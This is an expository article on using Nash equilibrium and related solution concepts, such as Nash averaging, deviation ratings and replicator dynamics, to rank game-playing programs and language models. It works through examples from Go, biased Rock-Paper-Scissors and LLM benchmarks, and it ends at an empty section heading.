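# Nash equilibrium and dynamic solution concepts for ranking strategies in games

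## Ranking agents as a game-theory problem

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's gain depends on what the others do. A solution concept is a rule for selecting which of a game's possible outcomes to recommend or expect. The best known is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Economists have long applied such concepts to markets, and biologists to animal conflict. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use them to rank agents, which here means anything that competes or that people compare in pairs, such as chess engines, bidding programs and language models.

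Programs that train far past human level by playing themselves can only be measured against one another, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. The evaluator has a table of who beat whom and how often, and must turn it into a ranking. There is more than one defensible way to do this, and the results can differ a good deal.

### From a table of results to a game

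Take three programs that play the board game Go. Two are variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo: one relies on a value network, which estimates who is winning from the position on the board, and the other on a policy network, which proposes moves. The third, Zen, is a rival program. Balduzzi and colleagues give these win rates for the program in the row against the program in the column:

| | Value net | Policy net | Zen |
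|---|---|---|---|
| Value net | – | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Policy net | 0.3 | – | 1.0 |
| Zen | 0.6 | 0.0 | – |

The value net usually beats the policy net, the policy net always beats Zen, and Zen usually beats the value net. To turn win rates into payoffs, count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. A program that wins with probability p then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 per game on average, and a program that meets its own copy earns 0:

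| | Value net | Policy net | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value net | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Policy net | −0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Zen | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0 |

Suppose two people must each enter one program in a match without knowing the other's pick. They are playing a game whose strategies are whole programs, which researchers call an empirical game, or meta-game. The nine numbers in the table are the winnings of the person who picks the row, and the individual moves of Go are left out.

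The method is over twenty years old, and *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys its use on auctions, markets, recreational games and computer security. In its simplest form, the analyst runs a simulator many times for each combination of strategies and averages the payoffs. In the survey's example, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to the goods already in hand. Three strategies for three bidders make 27 combinations, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten need to be simulated. Estimated from 10,000 runs, a bidder's average payoff is 51.5 when all three offer the fraction 0.3. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who alone switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) builds its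 payoff table similarly, simulating pairs of strategies from many starting states and recording payoffs once both strategies have settled down.

An empirical game is still a model. The simulator may only approximate the real situation, the payoff table has sampling error, and it includes only the strategies somebody thought to add. Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but doesn't add missing strategies, so "best" in such a ranking means best among the agents in the table.

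### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A pure strategy is a single choice, such as "enter Zen". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as "enter Zen or the value net with equal probability". In an empirical game, the same distribution can also describe a large population in which half the members use Zen and half use the value net. The calculations are the same under both interpretations, but the interpretations raise different questions. A profile lists one strategy for each player. It is pure if no one randomizes and mixed otherwise.

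A player's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Against the coin-tossing opponent, the value net earns ½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.2) = −0.1, Zen earns ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1, and the policy net earns ½ × (−0.4) + ½ × 1.0 = 0.3. The strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent is called the best response, which here is the policy net.

The Go game is zero-sum, so whatever one side wins, the other loses. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel, and players may share some interests. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with two people who want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one. Agreeing on Bach gives them payoffs of 3 and 2, agreeing on Stravinsky gives them 2 and 3, and going separately gives both 0.

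A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In symbols, write uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for player i's expected payoff from strategy σᵢ when the others play σ₋ᵢ. The profile σ is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every pure alternative sᵢ,

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

Checking deviations to pure strategies is enough to verify a Nash equilibrium, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies. For the same reason, all the pure strategies a player mixes in equilibrium must give that player the same expected payoff. If one gave more, the player would do better by using it more often.

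The auction has a pure equilibrium with all three bidders at 0.3, because a bidder who moves alone in either direction loses money. The Go game has no pure equilibrium, because whichever program one person enters, the other has a program that beats it, and the loser then wants to switch. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can mix strategies. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes an equilibrium as a best reply to itself.

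Measured payoffs are never exact, so analysts also need a definition of approximate equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies alone. According to *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), if the payoff estimates are within ε of the true payoffs, an exact equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game. The paper uses this result to derive how many matches a reliable table requires.

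### Why one number per agent fails on cycles

Most people who rank players instead use a rating, usually some descendant of the system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. Basketball, football and language model leaderboards have adopted it too. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp et al., 2025) describes one such leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where users submit prompts and each model receives an Elo score for how it compares with the others.

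Elo gives each agent i a single number rᵢ. The predicted probability that i beats j depends only on the difference:

p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400)).

In the Elo system, two agents with equal ratings are equally likely to win, and a lead of 400 points means about a 91% chance of winning. After each match, an agent's rating changes by a constant, typically 16 or 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and its predicted chance of winning. An evaluator who already has a batch of games can instead fit all the ratings at once by choosing the ones that make the observed results most probable. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives the formula.

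Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under the best-fitting Elo ratings, each agent's predicted win rates, summed over its opponents, must equal the sum of its actual win rates. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, each strategy always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so if every strategy plays the other two equally often, its actual win rates sum to 1. If the fitted ratings were unequal, the top-rated strategy would have a predicted win rate of at least ½ against both opponents and more than ½ against at least one, for a total above 1, which contradicts the fit. All three ratings must therefore be equal, however many games are played, and Elo predicts even odds for every pair even though each match has a certain winner.

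Under Elo, the logarithm of the odds that i beats j is proportional to rᵢ − rⱼ, and these differences cancel around a loop: (rᵢ − rⱼ) + (rⱼ − rₖ) + (rₖ − rᵢ) = 0. Elo can therefore fit the data exactly only if the observed log-odds also sum to zero around every triple. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors where the favourite wins each matchup 90% of the time, each log-odds is ln 9, about 2.2, and the three sum to 6.6, so no Elo ratings fit the results exactly.

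This condition can fail even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clearly A, B, C, but ratings that match the first two figures imply that A beats C only 57% of the time. Elo therefore assumes that the margins add up, as well as that the order is consistent.

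On the Go programs, Elo makes the worse kind of error, predicting the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. When Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo to eight programs, including the three above, the ratings gave the policy net a 59% chance against the value net (the true figure is 30%) and the value net a 58% chance against Zen (the true figure is 40%). They then gave each program two extra numbers to capture cyclic interactions, and the model predicted the right favourite in all three matches, with 72% for the value net over the policy net, 98% for the policy net over Zen and 55% for Zen over the value net. The extra numbers correct the predictions, but they describe who beats whom around the cycle without placing any program above another, so the evaluator still needs a principle for ranking.

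Cycles also occur outside the three Go programs. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites reports of them in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that Elo's assumption fails even on records of human chess, the game for which Elo designed the system.

### Three small games

Three games small enough to solve by hand will serve as test cases throughout. In each cell of the first two tables, the row player's payoff comes first.

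In Matching Pennies each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In any pure profile, the loser can win by switching strategies. The other player then has the same reason to switch, so the switches cycle through all four cells and no pure profile is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each strategy with probability ½, and each has an expected payoff of 0. SageMath's *Normal form games with N players* computes the same payoff.

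The coordination game reverses the column player's interests. Both players win if they match.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has three equilibria: both play A, both play B, or both toss a fair coin and earn ½ on average. Liu and colleagues make the same point with the example of driving on the left or right side of the road. Both are equilibria, and it is unclear which an evaluator should use.

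The last example is a lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors. In the standard game, where a win pays 1 and a loss −1, the unique equilibrium plays each strategy a third of the time, as MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* records. In the biased version Paper beats Rock by 0.5, Rock beats Scissors by 1, and Scissors beats Paper by only 0.1. The game is zero-sum, so the row player's payoffs are enough:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
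|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Paper | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |

To find the equilibrium, let r, p and s be the probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors. All three strategies must earn the same payoff against this mixture, and because the game is symmetric, that payoff is 0. For Rock, −0.5p + s = 0, so p = 2s. For Paper, 0.5r − 0.1s = 0, so s = 5r and p = 10r. Since the probabilities add to 1, r = 1/16, p = 5/8 and s = 5/16. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) reports the same values for its biased game.

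Adding up each row puts Rock first with 0.5, ahead of Paper with 0.4 and Scissors with −0.9, yet Rock has the smallest weight in the equilibrium. Rock's total is high because it beats Scissors by a wide margin, but an opponent who expects Rock will play Paper. In a three-way cycle like this one, each strategy's equilibrium weight is proportional to the margin in the match between the other two, so Rock's weight is small because Scissors beats Paper by so little.

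### What a ranking is for

Whether Rock should rank first or last depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Nash equilibrium addresses which strategy a rational player should choose against equally rational opponents, so rankings computed from equilibria are prescriptive. An evaluator may instead want a descriptive ranking, based on which strategies persist when players keep adapting to one another. Omidshafiei and colleagues draw this distinction, and the biased game shows why it matters. A population of Rock players gives way to Paper, Paper to Scissors, and Scissors to Rock again. None of the three disappears for good, and α-Rank, Omidshafiei and colleagues' method for scoring strategies by how long they last, gives each of them one third.

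Someone choosing a program for a single match against a strong, unfamiliar opponent has reason to prefer 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, while someone predicting which trading strategies will be in use in a market next year has more reason to care about persistence. The prescriptive reading is best justified in two-player zero-sum games, where, as Liu and colleagues note, an opponent cannot exploit a player who uses any equilibrium strategy. It is much less useful in the coordination game, where a player who follows the "both play A" equilibrium earns nothing if the partner follows "both play B".

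Persistence is defined only relative to a dynamic, a rule for how the players adapt that takes the current mix of strategies to the next one. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player's next move is a best response to the frequencies of the others' past moves. A rule that runs in continuous time is called a flow. It gives the mix after any length of time from any starting mix, and running it for two hours and then three gives the same result as running it for five. A fixed point is a mix that the rule leaves unchanged. Fixed points and Nash equilibria overlap but are not the same. Under the replicator dynamic, in which strategies that earn more than the average spread, the coordination game has five fixed points: the even mixture and all four pure profiles. Two of those pure profiles are mismatches, which are not Nash equilibria because either player would gain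 by switching. They are still fixed points because the dynamic works by copying, and nobody can copy a strategy that nobody plays. A population that starts away from a fixed point may never reach it.

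## How a Nash equilibrium is turned into a ranking

The simplest way to rank agents from a payoff table is to average each agent's results over all its opponents. This weights every opponent equally, so an agent can rank higher by heavily beating weak opponents that no sensible rival would choose. With a Nash equilibrium, the weights come from the payoffs instead, and opponents that a careful player would not use get zero weight.

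The case for these weights is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. If such a game has several equilibria, they all have the same value (the payoff when both sides play optimally), and a strategy from one remains optimal against a strategy from another. A computer can find an equilibrium quickly by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. None of these results requires assumptions about how players learn.

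### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues built a rating method, Nash averaging, on these facts. It starts from a table A whose entry Aᵢⱼ measures how well agent i does against agent j. The table must be antisymmetric, meaning Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. They fill it with log-odds, ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)), where pᵢⱼ is i's chance of beating j. Log-odds are infinite when one agent always wins, as the policy net does against Zen, but the payoffs 2p − 1 used earlier are also antisymmetric and stay finite.

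Two imaginary players now each choose a mixture of agents, p and q, and the first player receives Σᵢⱼ pᵢAᵢⱼqⱼ from the second. Neither side has an advantage, so the value of the game is 0. A mixture p is therefore an equilibrium strategy exactly when no agent makes a profit against it:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ ≤ 0 for every agent i.

More than one mixture may pass this test. Suppose agents 1 and 2 always draw with each other, agent 1 beats agent 3 by 1, and agent 2 beats agent 3 by 3. Any mixture of agents 1 and 2 is then an equilibrium strategy. Nash averaging picks the equilibrium strategy with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. In this example, that strategy plays agents 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each.

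Only one equilibrium mixture has the highest entropy. The proof in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* uses the facts that any blend of two equilibrium mixtures is also an equilibrium mixture and that entropy is strictly concave. If two different equilibrium mixtures shared the highest entropy, the mixture halfway between them would have higher entropy, which is a contradiction. Both players get the same mixture because the game is symmetric.

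Finally, each agent's rating is its expected payoff against the chosen mixture p*:

nᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼp*ⱼ.

Agents 1 and 2 get 0, and agent 3 gets ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−3) = −2. Agent 3's rating would have been −1 under an equilibrium that used only agent 1 and −3 under one that used only agent 2, so the result depends on the entropy rule.

No agent can rate above 0. If each entry in the table is the difference between two agents' skill numbers, Aᵢⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ, the most skilled agent gets all the weight and every other agent's rating is its skill minus the top agent's. If every row of the table adds up to zero, as in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the weights are equal and all agents tie. Most real tables fall between these cases and have no simple formula.

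### Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors

For the biased game, the earlier calculation gave the mixture (1/16, 5/8, 5/16) for Rock, Paper and Scissors. The no-profit test shows that it is the only equilibrium strategy. With r, p and s for the three probabilities, the test requires 2s ≤ p for Rock, 10r ≤ 2s for Paper and p ≤ 10r for Scissors. Together these say p ≤ 10r ≤ 2s ≤ p, so all three quantities must be equal, and only one mixture has that property. The entropy rule therefore has nothing to decide, and the ratings follow:

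| | Weight in the equilibrium | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/16 | −0.5 × 5/8 + 1 × 5/16 = 0 |
| Paper | 5/8 | 0.5 × 1/16 − 0.1 × 5/16 = 0 |
| Scissors | 5/16 | −1 × 1/16 + 0.1 × 5/8 = 0 |

The weight column shows how often a careful player should use a strategy. The rating column shows what a player can expect from using that strategy against a careful opponent who does not adjust. Nash averaging ranks Paper and Rock equally, even though Paper has ten times Rock's weight. Sorting by weight would instead put Paper first and Rock last. A rating of 0 does not make a strategy safe to repeat, because real opponents adjust.

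Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, call a ranking by weight a mass rating and a ranking by expected payoff a payoff rating. All strategies with positive weight in a Nash equilibrium receive the same payoff rating, which they call the grouping property. They regard these ties as a merit, because a rating shouldn't separate strategies that beat one another in a circle. For example, the three Go programs have equilibrium weights of 5/8 for the value net, 1/8 for the policy net and 1/4 for Zen, but all three have a payoff rating of 0. This doesn't help an evaluator who wants a single winner, but there isn't one in the table, because each program loses to one of the others.

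### Agents against tasks

The same method works when agents face tasks instead of each other. One player picks agents to make the score high, and the other picks tasks to make it low. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games, rescaled from 0 to 1 on each game. The agents included a human baseline and a program that moved at random. The human tied for first with the best programs. The researchers conclude that the programs had better-than-human averages because the test suite had too many games that suited them.

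Their solver finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the one with the highest entropy. The tie for first holds whichever equilibrium it finds, because in a zero-sum game any strategy with positive weight in one equilibrium earns the highest payoff against every equilibrium strategy of the opponent.

The adversarial choice of tasks is harder to defend because it puts the weight on whatever the agents find hardest, whether or not anyone cares about those tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that Nash averaging takes control away from the evaluator, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights. They also say that it works best on a diverse set of agents and tasks, since it can't distinguish two tasks unless some agent performs differently on them.

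### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists arrived at the same construction decades earlier, which they call maximal lotteries. Marris and colleagues trace it to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. The margin between two candidates is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, and the margins for all pairs form an antisymmetric table. A maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability of winning, chosen so that no candidate beats the lottery on average. It is therefore an equilibrium strategy of the game whose payoffs are these margins.

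Suppose three voters rank three candidates in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Every candidate loses to another, and the maximal lottery gives each a one-third chance of winning.

The election uses the weights directly by drawing the winner from the lottery, while Nash averaging rates each agent by how well it does against the equilibrium mixture. The payoffs in an election table are differences between counts of voters. Nash averaging can use any margins, so it keeps information about how decisively one agent beats another.

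### More than one equilibrium

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the choice of equilibrium can reverse the ranking. In the coordination game, rating each of the row player's strategies by its payoff against the column player's equilibrium strategy gives a different result for each of the three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 1 | 0 |
| Both play B | 0 | 1 |
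| Both toss a fair coin | ½ | ½ |

Choosing the highest-entropy equilibrium means choosing the coin toss, which treats A and B alike. But the coin toss is the worst of the three equilibria for both players, because they miss each other half the time.

The proof that the highest-entropy equilibrium is unique also fails here, because blends of equilibria need not be equilibria. For example, if both players choose A three quarters of the time, A yields an average payoff of ¾ and B yields ¼, so each player would do better by always playing A. Liu and colleagues show that the entropy rule has another weakness in general-sum games. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight, duplicating one action changes which equilibrium the rule selects.

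Computing an equilibrium is also harder. It is like following a path through a maze of one-way corridors in which each room has at most one entrance and one exit. Someone who starts in a room with an exit but no entrance must reach a dead end, because the path can never loop back and the number of rooms is finite. But a short description can define a maze with an astronomical number of rooms, so following the path may take far too long.

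PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 result by Chen, Deng and Teng showing that approximating an equilibrium is also hard. Unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, no algorithm can approximate an equilibrium to whatever precision is chosen in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and that precision.

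These are worst-case results, and solvers can find equilibria in many games of moderate size. But an evaluator also needs the method to return the same equilibrium each time, and a reason to prefer that equilibrium to the others.

### Payoff ratings from correlated play

One way out is to let the players coordinate. Suppose a traffic light, or any other device that both players trust, draws a pure profile at random from a publicly known distribution and tells each player their part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing the instruction. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by deciding, before the draw, to ignore the device and always play one fixed strategy. In symbols, if μ(a) is the probability of profile a, the coarse version requires for every player i and every fixed strategy aᵢ′ that

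Σₐ μ(a) [uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ 0.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, since players who randomize independently are a special case. The condition is also linear in μ, so any weighted average of solutions is also a solution, the entropy rule again picks exactly one, and standard software can find it. The average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, even if the learners never reach a Nash equilibrium.

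Marris and colleagues rate a strategy by its expected payoff on the occasions when the device recommends it:

rᵢ(aᵢ) = Σ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) μ(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ).

To choose μ, they replace the 0 in the equilibrium condition with a number ε and find the smallest ε that some distribution can satisfy. This minimum may be negative, in which case ignoring the device always lowers a player's expected payoff. They then take the highest-entropy distribution for an ε just above the minimum. This slack gives every profile some probability, so every strategy gets a rating.

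In the coordination game, the device tosses one coin for both players and assigns both to A or both to B. Each strategy then rates 1 (very slightly less with the slack), twice its rating when the players toss separate coins. In the concert game from the previous section, the device alternates evenly between Bach and Stravinsky. For the player who prefers Bach, Bach then rates 3 and Stravinsky 2, whereas both rate 1.2 under the mixed Nash equilibrium.

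Rankings from real data are only as reliable as the match results they are computed from. Marris and colleagues rated the 20 clubs of the 2018/19 English Premier League from their match results. Liverpool beat every club except Manchester City, which drew with several weaker sides. Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester, and Leicester beat Chelsea. The equilibrium puts most of its weight on City and the three clubs in this cycle, and all four share the top rating, although Leicester and Crystal Palace finished in the middle of the table. Each pair of clubs meets only twice in a season, so a few lucky results could have created the cycle.

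Their tennis example has three players, one of whom chooses the court surface while the other two choose among Djokovic, Federer and Nadal. The surface player does well when matches are close. Of the 144 matches in the data, 84 took place on hard courts, 48 on clay and 12 on grass. Grass produced the closest matches and received most of the weight, so Djokovic came out strongest mainly because of those 12 matches. An average over all matches would have favoured whoever was best on hard courts, but it would have used more data.

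### Deviation ratings

Payoff ratings can change when someone adds a copy of a strategy. Marris and colleagues designed deviation ratings to remove this flaw in games with any number of players. A strategy's rating is the expected change in payoff for a player who ignores the device and always plays that strategy. The coarse equilibrium condition requires this change to be zero or negative.

The algorithm works downwards from the best strategies:

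1. Find the distribution μ that makes the largest of these gains, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Some strategies' gains cannot go any lower without raising another above the maximum. Fix those gains as the strategies' ratings.
3. Keeping them fixed, minimize the largest gain among the remaining strategies, and repeat until every strategy has a rating.

Each round solves a linear program that fixes the rating of at least one strategy, so there are at most as many rounds as strategies. Several distributions may solve the final program, but they all give the same ratings, so the algorithm does not have to choose among equilibria. In the coordination game, a player who always plays A while the partner follows the shared coin earns ½ instead of 1. The same holds for B, so every strategy has a rating of ½ − 1 = −½.

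According to the paper, its ratings equal Nash averages in two-player zero-sum games, apart from a constant. This is true when there is only one equilibrium, as in biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, where both methods rate all three strategies 0. It can fail when there are several. In the earlier example of three agents, where the first two always draw, the algorithm fixes agents 1 and 2 at 0, then pushes agent 3 as low as possible by putting all the weight on agent 2, which beats it by more than agent 1 does. Agent 3 is rated −3, compared with −2 under Nash averaging.

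Marris and colleagues applied the method to August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark that scores language models on 18 tasks. In their game, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a task. Each model player earns its model's score minus the other's, and the task player earns the size of that difference. This corrects a fault of the adversarial set-up, since a task that every model fails no longer gets any weight.

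Plain averages and Elo gave almost identical ratings. Deviation ratings tied four models for first place, each because of a different strength: Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at generating code, Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarizing, GPT-4o at a word-grouping puzzle and Llama 3.1 405B at a mixed category of tasks. These strengths would tell a buyer who needs a model for one use more than the tie would.

The paper also repeats the Atari comparison with newer programs. Under a plain average, the human baseline comes 18th of 20, ahead of only an early program called DQN and random play. Under deviation ratings in the three-player version, it comes 7th because it still does fairly well on some games where many programs do poorly. In 2018 it had tied for first.

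### Rating language models with a selected equilibrium

Liu and colleagues kept Nash equilibrium and looked for a principled way to choose among a game's equilibria. In their game, one player chooses a prompt and two others, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model. A judge compares the two models' answers to the prompt and gives the king a score between −1 and 1. The rebel gets the negative of that score, or −1 if it chose the same model as the king, which discourages both players from settling on one favourite. The prompt player gets the absolute value of the king's score, so it looks for prompts that separate the models.

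To select an equilibrium, they start with players who barely respond to payoffs and gradually make them more responsive. At each stage, player i chooses strategy a with probability proportional to

tᵢ(a) × exp(uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) / τ),

where x₋ᵢ is what the others are doing and τ is a "temperature". At high temperatures, the player follows the starting distribution tᵢ. As τ falls towards zero, better strategies crowd out worse ones, and the path ends at a Nash equilibrium. With a uniform starting distribution, this end point is the limiting logit equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 and which is unique in almost all games.

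A uniform start would give extra weight to any prompt that appears many times. Liu and colleagues therefore compare payoffs to measure how similar each pair of strategies is, and choose tᵢ to maximize a modified entropy that counts identical strategies as one. A model's rating is the payoff the king would get from switching to it, minus the king's equilibrium payoff. Liu and colleagues also compute a version with coarse correlated equilibria.

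Liu and colleagues used 500 prompts and the answers of 17 models, with eight judgements for each pair of models on each prompt. The resulting order was close to Elo's, with a few models moving by a place or two, and it stayed the same when the researchers added up to 500 copies of prompts chosen to hurt the leader. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first in the Nash version and tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in the correlated version. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers, so the experiment is better evidence about the rating method than about the models.

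The same paper includes a simulation of developers optimizing for a rating. In each round, a developer added a new model that took first place. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialized in whichever skill the initial prompts tested most, whereas under the equilibrium ratings, the focus kept shifting and the models improved across skills.

The language model game also shows how serious the selection problem can be. Liu and colleagues found 80 pure equilibria, each with a single prompt, so in any of them one prompt would decide the whole ranking. They also computed close approximations of 128 mixed equilibria, and each gave the models different ratings.

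To compare the 128 mixed equilibria, they calculated how well each player would do if it followed one equilibrium while the others might be following another. By total expected payoff, the equilibrium at the end of their path was the safest. They had found the other 127 by searching for equilibria with different ratings, and nobody knows how many more the game has.

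## How learning populations move, and why they cycle

In many games, players who keep adapting never settle on an equilibrium, so an evaluator faced with several equilibria can't simply use the one the players reach. The replicator dynamic, a simple model of a population whose members copy successful strategies, shows why this happens.

### Growth in proportion to payoff

Suppose Nᵢ members of a population use strategy i, and each gains copies at a rate equal to its payoff uᵢ. The copies may be offspring, imitators or new installations of a program. Then

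dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢuᵢ.

Write N for the size of the whole population and xᵢ = Nᵢ/N for strategy i's share. The population as a whole grows at a rate equal to the average payoff, ū = Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ, so the quotient rule gives

dxᵢ/dt = Nᵢuᵢ/N − Nᵢ(Nū)/N² = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

Under the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, a strategy's share of the population grows while the strategy earns more than the average and shrinks while it earns less.

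In the biased Rock-Paper-Scissors game with equal starting shares, Rock earns (−0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.17, Paper earns 0.13 and Scissors earns −0.30. The average is 0, so these payoffs are also the initial growth rates. Each is a row total from the payoff table divided by three, which is why a plain average of results correctly predicts initial growth from an even start. The prediction soon fails because Scissors becomes rare, leaving Rock with fewer opponents it can beat, and the cycle described earlier begins.

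If a game has separate roles, such as row and column, each role has its own population, and each strategy earns its payoff against the other population.

### From copying to learning

A single player can follow the same equation without any population. In the multiplicative weights algorithm, a player multiplies the probability of each strategy by e^(ηuᵢ) after every round and then rescales the results so that they add to 1:

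xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t)e^(ηuᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ(t)e^(ηuⱼ).

Here uᵢ is what strategy i would have earned against the opponents' current mixture, and η is the learning rate. When η is small, e^(ηu) is close to 1 + ηu, so the new probability is about xᵢ(1 + ηuᵢ)/(1 + ηū), or xᵢ + ηxᵢ(uᵢ − ū). If each round lasts η units of time, dividing the change by η and letting η shrink to zero gives the replicator equation.

Multiplicative weights belongs to a larger family called follow-the-regularized-leader. The "leader" is the strategy with the highest total payoff so far. A player who always uses the leader is following fictitious play, and an opponent can exploit the sudden switches. A regularized player instead chooses the mixture x that maximizes

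Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ − h(x),

where yᵢ is strategy i's total payoff so far and h is a penalty on concentrated mixtures. If h(x) = Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, the best mixture has xᵢ proportional to e^(yᵢ), and differentiating it gives the replicator equation again. A penalty on the squared length of x gives the projection dynamic, under which strategies can vanish and later return.

All these rules are forms of no-regret learning. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that in continuous time a player's average regret after time t is at most Ω/t, whatever the opponents do, where Ω is the gap between the largest and smallest values of h. For the entropy penalty with three strategies, Ω = ln 3, so after 100 units of time the player's average payoff is at most 0.011 below that of the best fixed strategy. When play proceeds in discrete rounds, the worst-case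 bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t. Both bounds limit a player's regret but don't determine where play goes.

### Two games with the same mixed equilibrium

In Matching Pennies, let x and y be the row and column players' probabilities of heads. Heads earns the row player y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1, and tails earns the opposite. With only two strategies, the gap between heads and the average is (1 − x) times the gap between heads and tails, so the replicator equations are

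dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1),

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Now follow the product V = x(1 − x)y(1 − y). By the chain rule,

(1/V) dV/dt = 2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) − 2(1 − 2y)(2x − 1) = 0.

V therefore never changes. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are ½, and is smaller everywhere else, so play that starts away from the equilibrium cannot reach it. Play cannot reach a pure strategy either, because V would have to fall to 0.

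Suppose the row player starts at x = 0.9 and the column player at y = 0.5, so V = 0.0225. The players chase each other as before, and both probabilities swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Starting closer to the equilibrium gives a smaller loop, and play never moves from one loop to another.

The coordination game has an equilibrium at the same point, but its replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1),

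dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Here x and y are the two players' probabilities of choosing A. With a = x − ½ and b = y − ½, the dynamics near the even mixture are da/dt ≈ b/2 and db/dt ≈ a/2, so the sum a + b grows like e^(t/2) while the difference a − b shrinks. Play converges to the even mixture only if it starts on the line x + y = 1. From any other interior start, both players end up at A if x + y is above 1 and at B if it is below.

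Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (2018), use this pair of games to question whether the coordination game's mixed equilibrium should count as an outcome. Their doubt applies to ranking because the rule that selects the highest-entropy equilibrium selects this one. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, trace the problem to indifference. At an interior equilibrium, all of a player's strategies earn the same payoff, so the equilibrium condition holds whether the players' interests are aligned or opposed. The two cases can be distinguished only by how payoffs change near the equilibrium.

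### Why play keeps returning in zero-sum games

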